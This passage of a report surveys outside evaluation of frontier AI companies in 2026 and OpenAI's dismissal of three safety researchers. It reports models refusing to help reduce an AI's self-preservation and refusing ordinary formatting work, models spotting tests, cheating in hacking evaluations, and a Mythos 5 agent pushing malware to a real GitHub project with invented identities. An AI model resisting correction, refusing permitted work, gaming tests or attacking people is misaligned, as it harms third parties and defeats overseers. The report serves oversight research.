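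A cleverer group would keep the evaluators and mislead them. METR depended on the companies to identify their most capable models and to describe their monitoring. Its confidence that people could learn something from the models' written reasoning depended partly on the companies' statements that they hadn't deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. METR ran some checks of its own, such as testing how well the models performed without written reasoning and how misleading that reasoning could be. But a company could present its second-best model as its best, or lie about how it had trained the best one. METR would then publish an honest report based on false information, which the group could cite as proof that everything was fine. This would be worse for early warning than having no report, because it would make people less suspicious.

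An evaluator who can speak privately to staff and look at training records is much harder to fool, because a group trying to deceive them has to keep many people and files consistent with the lie. According to a Reuters story carried by NDTV, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff and be open about limits on access. After the Hugging Face attack, it had also called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of serious incidents. According to The Decoder, it wanted those experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Leaders who had turned hostile would refuse these requests, but outsiders could notice a refusal more easily than a false answer on a questionnaire.

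### Earlier testing before release

Before 2026, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before their release. The US and British governments ran their first joint test in 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FedScoop, *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*). OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) in a survey that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its o3 model, and that testers had received early versions as well as the final candidates. Apollo, which specialises in testing whether models deceive people, also tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 that year. It found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. The warning came in time for Anthropic to act on it, and Anthropic released a later version. The public learned of the warning because Anthropic chose to publish it in the model's system card. By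 October 2025, some outsiders had access to more than the model. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it received the unredacted text, a draft internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, and interviews with key employees.

Apollo Research later argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model comes too late. Some of the worst risks arise while a model is in use only inside the company, many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. Apollo was trying to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's argument, because a test before public release would not have included the internal research model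 that did most of the damage.

### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Within a week more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed an open letter on what such arrangements would need to be credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to choose evaluators that have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks each company to admit several evaluators and let them say publicly where they disagree. At the end of September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, committing them to independent outside auditors but leaving them considerable control over what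 the auditors could see.

Anthropic acted first, reaching an agreement with METR in October that meets many of the letter's requirements, since METR is a nonprofit and Anthropic can't veto its findings. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. The team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it leaves fewer people at METR who could spot a mistake or notice that the team had become too friendly with Anthropic.

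Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. An important difference is that bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't send them away when it dislikes their questions, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms than METR. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access, with METR at the highest and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, at the lowest. Evaluators at the lowest level conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business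 group since December 2025. This seems to conflict with the open letter's condition about other commercial business. Accenture may still do good technical work, but it has more to lose than METR if it embarrasses Anthropic.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, whose tasks are described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and separately assess its monitoring. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs and report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.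 Its role looks more like a contractor's than an inspector's, as Mowshowitz (2026) also observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo's assignment is the most relevant to early warning. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, where the claims they check will include one that no test of a finished model could settle, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

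The rules on talking to staff are much more restrictive. OpenAI has approved certain employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an unapproved member of the team that saw the agents' message board in May had gone to Apollo about it, OpenAI would have learned of the approach before Apollo learned what that person had seen. Apollo also can't publish what it hears from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo has the useful protection of being able to say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, though readers would learn only that something was missing.

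Critics say this falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge but welcomes the programme anyway, because OpenAI acted voluntarily and chose credible partners. Both points seem right. The lack of access to Slack matters a great deal for early warning, because those messages are where an evaluator would be most likely to find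 a worry that nobody had thought to report.

### Whether METR repeated the exercise

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026, but it appears not to have published a second one by December. It did publish studies of single companies, on varying terms. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to test its monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities, which OpenAI says it has fixed. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers had no right to reveal that it had done so.

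The other study, published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October, including results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026), and METR conceded that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued in a statement that the details would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster (reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

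McCandlish's reason is serious, because a report that helped every developer speed up could make the danger worse. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and readers couldn't tell the difference. METR's researchers could, because they had seen the evidence before Anthropic removed it. They were also free to say that important findings were missing, which they had not been free to do at OpenAI in the summer.

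## Testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, unlike METR, a private group that companies can stop inviting. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls AISI the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. Much of AISI's testing measures what models can do, such as how well they hack. In 2026 it also published work on whether models do things nobody asked them to do.

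### A search for sabotage that found none

AI companies use their own models to help with safety research. A misaligned model could do this work badly on purpose, so that later models keep the faults that researchers are trying to remove. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 for this kind of sabotage.

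The researchers told each model that it was a research assistant inside an AI company. A second model (Sonnet 4.5 again) simulated the workplace, playing the colleagues and making up the output of every command. In some scenarios, the tested model had to help make an AI less inclined to preserve itself, and in some versions that AI was the tested model itself. The tested model could sabotage the task by doing it badly without saying so.

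An automatic grader flagged a few conversations as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged every one a false alarm, mostly because the model had a reasonable justification. But Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. They argued, for example, that a model's wish to preserve itself was sometimes valid, or that an AI shouldn't take part in its own training. Sonnet 4.5 also refused a real request from AISI's staff to format the text of the scenarios. A refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage because it is visible, but developers would still want to know that a model objects to some kinds of correction.

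The test found no sabotage that the developers could have noticed first. Souly and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic already knew about the refusals. In November 2025, AISI had described its tests of the three Claude models as part of an ongoing collaboration with Anthropic, so Anthropic presumably heard about the refusals early.

The tests that found no sabotage covered only one kind of it, in a limited set of scenarios. AISI also couldn't read GPT-5's reasoning, which made bad intentions harder to spot in that model. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident that nobody would catch it.

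### Why a clean result may mean little

A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, can behave well during the test and badly afterwards. In the sabotage study, Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered directly and 36.3% when it reasoned first. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. These figures include passing mentions, and the models often carried on as if the situation were real. They leave out any suspicion that a model didn't write down.

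The researchers separated two ways a model might recognize a test, by its setting and by its task. They made the setting realistic by copying the structure of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They then gave the models pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model was right only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could readily pick out the sabotage scenarios because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive, a problem that a more realistic setting can't fix.

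An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a misaligned model would sabotage one in five tasks of a certain kind in real work, and a tester gives it 50 of them. If it never suspects a test, its chance of completing all 50 without sabotage is about 1 in 70,000, so a clean result is excellent evidence that the model doesn't sabotage tasks at that rate. If it instead recognises 95% of the tests and behaves well in those, it sabotages only 1% of the tasks on average, and its chance of a clean result rises to about 60%, with transcripts that look just as blameless to the tester.

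A model may also recognise tests run by the company's own testers. But those testers can read records of the model's real work, where there is no test to recognise, and AISI can't unless the company shares them. Evaluation awareness therefore makes everyone's tests less useful and ordinary logs more important, which supports the view that insiders could manage without outside testers.

Outside evaluators may also find it hard to hide their identity from the models they test. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and took steps to conceal where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one of the people operating it. A model could use such information to behave well only when government inspectors are testing it.

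### Cheating that the developers already knew about

In its hacking tests, AISI asks a model to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated network, and sets limits on how the model may do so. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, researchers had an AI monitor read the records of these tests and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. All of the models cheated some of the time, by searching the internet for solutions, attacking machines that weren't the target, or probing the scoring software for the answer. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, puts the number of models at five. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than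 ability.

In one case, AISI accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote a program, ran it on an outside company's service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against weaker security.

The developers had already reported much the same behaviour. Many of the incidents in METR's catalogue came from Anthropic's system cards, and Anthropic had warned in April that Claude Mythos Preview could take "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". AISI acknowledges that others had already documented this kind of cheating.

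The institute's more useful contribution was to test two easy ways of detecting cheating. Asking the models worked badly, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading their chain of thought also missed a lot of cheating. Models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. METR was confident in monitors that read a model's reasoning when the model had to do difficult covert work, but looking up an answer takes hardly any reasoning. A company that relied only on written reasoning would therefore miss a good deal of everyday cheating.

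OpenAI or Anthropic could have done this study themselves, probably with better data. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of reasoning because it lacked full access to those models' reasoning. But without AISI, the public might not have had a comparison of several companies' models by an organization that doesn't sell any of them.

### The attacks of late July

Four days after AISI published its findings on cheating, agents in another AISI test began to act against real people. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models try to break into them over 122 runs. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking.

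One agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, searched the internet for words related to its task and found a real software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrongly took the project to be part of the exercise, submitted a malicious change, and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, reproduces part of AISI's technical account of what followed. A stranger warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, then planned to wait a few minutes before posting support from one of its false identities so that the support would look independent. The maintainer refused the change.

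AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs. This rate is a poor estimate of how often it would misbehave elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's long campaign. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused its accounts. In some runs, AISI's wording of the task led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But agents also attacked real targets in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

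AISI noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. The stranger on GitHub had recognised the malware while the agent was still active and could dispute it. Like OpenAI two weeks earlier, AISI had been running agents that attacked someone else. It published an account within a week, told the GitHub users involved, and said it intended to have METR review the incident.

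Anthropic already knew that its models could break into real systems. On 30 July, after AISI had caught its own agents but before AISI published, Anthropic disclosed three such cases, which happened when a testing partner connected Claude models to the internet by mistake. The attempts to deceive real people seem to have been new, and AISI had never seen them before. Anthropic later said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This may well be true of work on Anthropic's own computers, but AISI's cases and the three earlier ones happened on computers belonging to others.

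### The missing safeguards

The developers' main reply was that the test conditions were not normal. Anthropic stressed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Mythos 5 was "intentionally running without cyber safeguards for evaluation purposes". OpenAI made a similar point about a separate incident, disclosed the same day as AISI's, in which its models broke into a real website during tests by the security firm Irregular. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that those tests had reduced safeguards and didn't reflect ordinary use (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

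The reply is fair with regard to customers, and AISI makes the same point in its report, but it is a much weaker answer about misalignment. A filter blocks some of what a model attempts, but the model still attempts it, and developers sometimes run models with the filters off. OpenAI did this in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the episode in a simulation to investigate the model's motives. When they edited the model's summary of its progress to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked about as often as before. When they asked whether an attack would cause harm, the model frequently agreed that it would, and then attacked anyway. In its reasoning, it often concluded for unsound reasons that its targets were simulated.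 Other developers' models produced similar but weaker results.

In its own analysis, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from one point in the original record, and the model began the GitHub attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports both sets of findings). The developer could therefore reproduce the problem once it knew where to look.

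Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether training had improved the models or they had recognised the test. More tests of the same kind can't settle this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right, because Mythos 5 reached that conclusion whenever it was convenient.

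### Harm done by the testers

Outside testing can harm people. Willison was surprised that AISI ran the agents with no restriction on their network access. Because the filters were also off, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI found no lasting harm, but in several cases only a careful human prevented it. AISI also admits that it judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. A developer could reasonably cite this episode when refusing access to a tester, and a ruling group with worse motives could cite it too.

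AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most of the work. It had also begun to study the same kind of attack without real victims. In a fully simulated test in September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people use, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulation protects the public, but it gives a model more reason to think that nothing it does is real, which makes the results harder to interpret.

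### Who decides what AISI may test

AISI has no legal right to see any model. It relies on developers to share them voluntarily, and for years the largest developers generally did. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI, although similar American organisations had received it. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", as quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

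Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. The request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. An American official said that the companies were American and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

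Such a delay makes testing less useful even if AISI eventually gets the model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that Anthropic had used AISI's earlier findings to change its defences, and such changes are easiest to make before release.

AISI still had access to at least one leading developer's newest models at the end of the year. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI planned to try other companies' models next. These tests measured hacking ability, though, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s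 hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had again switched off the safeguards and had given the models an easier starting position than it intended.

### The American and European testers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Department of Commerce and also works through agreements with developers. In May 2026 the US government added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). In June President Trump signed an order for a voluntary process in which companies would share models 30 days before release. The order ruled out making this a licensing scheme, but *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* describes companies that had already found cooperation was not fully voluntary. By August the planned review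 covered only closed models, which outsiders can't download (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release*, 2026).

Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. The September request about AISI came from its Office of the National Cyber Director. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval before partners could use their most sensitive models. The White House called this voluntary as well, though people familiar with the matter disagreed. An American tester in late 2026 could therefore expect better access than a British one, but with the president's staff much more closely involved in the decisions.

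The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission's powers over general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This scrutiny doesn't depend on a developer's invitation, but a developer could avoid most of it by keeping its most worrying model for internal use or by not selling in Europe. The powers had also been enforceable for only a few months, so there was little evidence of how the Commission would handle a developer that resisted.

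### Outside the company, inside the state

A government tester is well placed to check a company whose leaders have become corrupt. It doesn't need the company's money, not all of its staff hope for jobs at the company, and it can call on the police and the security services. If executives at OpenAI were secretly training models to serve them, AISI or CAISI would have good reason to expose it.

AISI is a much weaker check on its own government. Its staff work for a department run by a minister, and the staff of CAISI, its US counterpart, ultimately answer to the president. Suppose a head of government wanted an AI system loyal to him personally, and a tester found signs that it was pursuing aims of its own. The tester would report this to the people who had ordered the system. They might well fix the fault, since they would want the system to be loyal, but they would have little reason to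 tell the public and could order the tester to keep quiet. If the government had already replaced the agency's leaders with loyalists, the agency might not detect the problem at all.

Nothing in the record shows AISI or CAISI suppressing a warning for political reasons. The White House also had an ordinary explanation for its September request, that it wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. But the episode shows how easily a government can decide which testers see a model. The White House appears to have simply asked two companies, and it did not need approval from a court or legislature.

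### Could a foreign institute do the job?

A foreign tester would be outside both the company and its government. British officials wouldn't lose their jobs for embarrassing an American president, and Britain would have a strong interest in knowing about a misaligned American system. AISI also has partners to share the work, including Germany and Australia, with which it has agreements.

A foreign institute would struggle to get the access it needed to find misalignment in a system that a ruling group used privately. It would need the internal model itself, with its filters off and its raw reasoning visible. It would need records of how the group used the model, because a model might recognise any test. It would also need a way to confirm that this was the model in use, and freedom to publish without the host government's consent. No government has given a foreign agency anything close to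 this. Some objections are reasonable, since a foreign institute with this much access could steal secrets or lose them to someone else.

The host government could also cut off access in a day. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic had to suspend access to both models. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, but a ruling group would have no reason to lift them. Shutting out a foreign institute would be as ambiguous a warning as a company's withdrawal from METR's exercise, because AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 even when Britain and the United States were on friendly terms and there was no sign of a coup.

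A foreign institute needs nobody's permission to test a model that it can buy or download. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI examined the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A foreign institute could study open-weight models to make a rough guess at a secret model's abilities, but it would learn almost nothing about the goals that the secret model's owners had trained it to pursue.

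Foreign governments can also monitor their own computers. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A ruling group in Washington could not have stopped him from disclosing this, but the warning came only after the break-in.

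## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can see a problem long before it affects anyone outside the company, but they can lose their jobs for talking about it. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after an inquiry into a leak. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say the company punished them for their work on safety. No public evidence establishes which account is correct.

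### How the leak inquiry reached them

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. Security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff named Ryan Greenblatt, who had studied the attack with METR, as the suspected leaker. They also found that some of the researchers had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and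 dismissed them. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information, and the researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

The leaked story concerned the readability of AI models' written reasoning, which the researchers had worked on for more than a year. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper urging companies to preserve it. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies should avoid more opaque designs, and Balesni posted it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a copy with the company's secrets removed, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

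Korbak had warned colleagues that METR wouldn't get enough access to investigate the attack properly. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. On 9 September, a public letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting and research suggesting that OpenAI may have limited the audit.

### Two accounts of the reason

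Korbak wrote in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026) that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He believes the three had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

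Wang was told she was dismissed for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email. According to Financial Express, she said OpenAI had given her this access for recruiting and its IT staff hadn't removed it when she asked. She said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

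OpenAI's research leaders said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. They described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company said staff weren't approved to use Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. It later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It has published no details.

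OpenAI's account has some support, since it had let these researchers criticise it openly. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects posts they wrote while still employed there. Balesni put the chance that AI would kill everyone above 10%, and Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. A company determined to silence critics would probably have acted sooner. But OpenAI has shown no evidence that any of the three leaked anything, and the reasons it gave Korbak and Balesni describe contact with outsiders, which was part of their work.

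Both accounts may be partly true. Investigators looking for a leak to an outside safety researcher will naturally start with the employees who talk to outside safety researchers. OpenAI could therefore have acted purely on security grounds and still removed the people who were most useful to outside evaluators. Balesni himself said that part of him hoped the explanation was innocent, and that tired and paranoid people had run the investigation badly. The disappearing messages, which Korbak calls standard security practice in Silicon Valley, make the question harder to settle because they might have cleared the researchers or proved OpenAI right.

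### Why a company might need secrecy

OpenAI had good reason to worry about security. Weeks earlier, authorities had arrested a Saudi national on suspicion of bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Spies could use what they stole to build dangerous systems with fewer safeguards.

Secrecy about designs can also serve the researchers' own cause. Pachocki said he feared a race to build models that nobody can monitor, and a leak explaining how to build one would help rivals join that race. But outsiders can know that a model is harder to monitor without knowing how to copy it. Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI acknowledges in its own paper on Astra that the model is harder to monitor.

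Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2024 (quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*) that letting safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary would destroy the trust that let staff at AI companies discuss catastrophic risk in public. They had long been free to do so, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept confidential information private. The danger is real, because managers who expect a safety researcher to leak will keep that person away from the most sensitive models, which most need checking.

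Employers also have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. These reasons explain OpenAI's public silence, but not why it would refuse the researchers a written explanation. It could also have shown its evidence to an independent person whom both sides trusted.

### What happened afterwards

In an open letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees dated 8 October, the researchers asked the company to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models monitorable and support open discussion with other safety researchers. They also asked for clear rules on how staff may work with outsiders. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations, though agreeing required little of it.

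Korbak had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but the two signed an agreement in November. Apollo's agreement was less encouraging in that it limits which employees may talk to Apollo freely. The limits make clear to staff what is allowed, but they leave little room for the informal contact that Korbak had with Greenblatt.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They also asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They set a deadline of 13 November.

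California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. These are a plaintiff's claims, and "lost control" may cover some minor incidents. But if the figure is right, a state official learned something important from OpenAI without an employee leaking it. The three researchers don't appear to have sued.

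### How one dismissal could weaken two channels

An employee who sees a warning sign can take it to the public or to an evaluator. Dismissing someone like Korbak could discourage both. Colleagues thinking of speaking publicly see that they might lose their jobs, and colleagues who work with evaluators learn that even an assigned contact can lose his job over how he handled that role.

Evaluators can ask only for records they know exist, so they need these colleagues to tell them about others. The researchers who studied the July attack, for example, depended on OpenAI's staff to find the right transcripts. A frightened colleague could answer every question truthfully but volunteer nothing. The evaluators might not notice that anything was missing, and neither would readers of their report.

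The size of the loss depends on how many people know about a sign of misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that ten employees know and each has a 20% chance of telling an evaluator. The chance that the evaluator hears about it is then 89%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 5%, the evaluator's chance of hearing falls to 40%. If only two employees know, it falls from 36% to 10%. The true figures would probably be lower, because colleagues tend to share the same fears and stay quiet together.

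It is much less certain whether OpenAI's staff became more afraid. Korbak says former colleagues told him they were scared to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang predicted that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was going on. Both may be right, but they are parties to the dispute, and the colleagues haven't spoken for themselves. Two other former employees, Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, criticised the dismissals, and Mishkin expected them to discourage dissent. Mowshowitz observes that current employees didn't comment. They might have been afraid, but they might also have thought that OpenAI was right or that a personnel matter was none of their business.

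Some evidence also suggests that the dismissals didn't cause a general silence. Less than eight weeks later, more than two dozen sources spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios didn't name them, and some may not have worked at OpenAI. Fear could plausibly reduce open criticism and frank conversations with evaluators while anonymous leaks continue. That would weaken early warning, because journalists, unlike evaluators inside the company, usually can't check a claim against company records.

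Comparing what employees do before and after the dismissals would provide better evidence. For example, Wang said that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, which she guessed was 8–10% of staff at the leading AI companies. If far fewer OpenAI employees signed a similar petition in 2027, that would suggest a chilling effect. Evaluators could also publish how many employees approach them each month.

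### What employees have revealed

Staff at AI companies have spoken out for years, but they have rarely revealed a specific misaligned behaviour that the public didn't already know about.

| Case | What the public learned | New misaligned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, dismissed by OpenAI in April 2024 | His complaint that OpenAI guarded its secrets badly | No |
| "Right to Warn" letter, June 2024 | Staff felt unable to speak about risks | No |
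| Complaint to the US financial regulator, July 2024 | OpenAI's allegedly illegal restrictions on staff | No |
| People familiar with the Hugging Face investigation, July 2026 | OpenAI had noticed the attack late | No |
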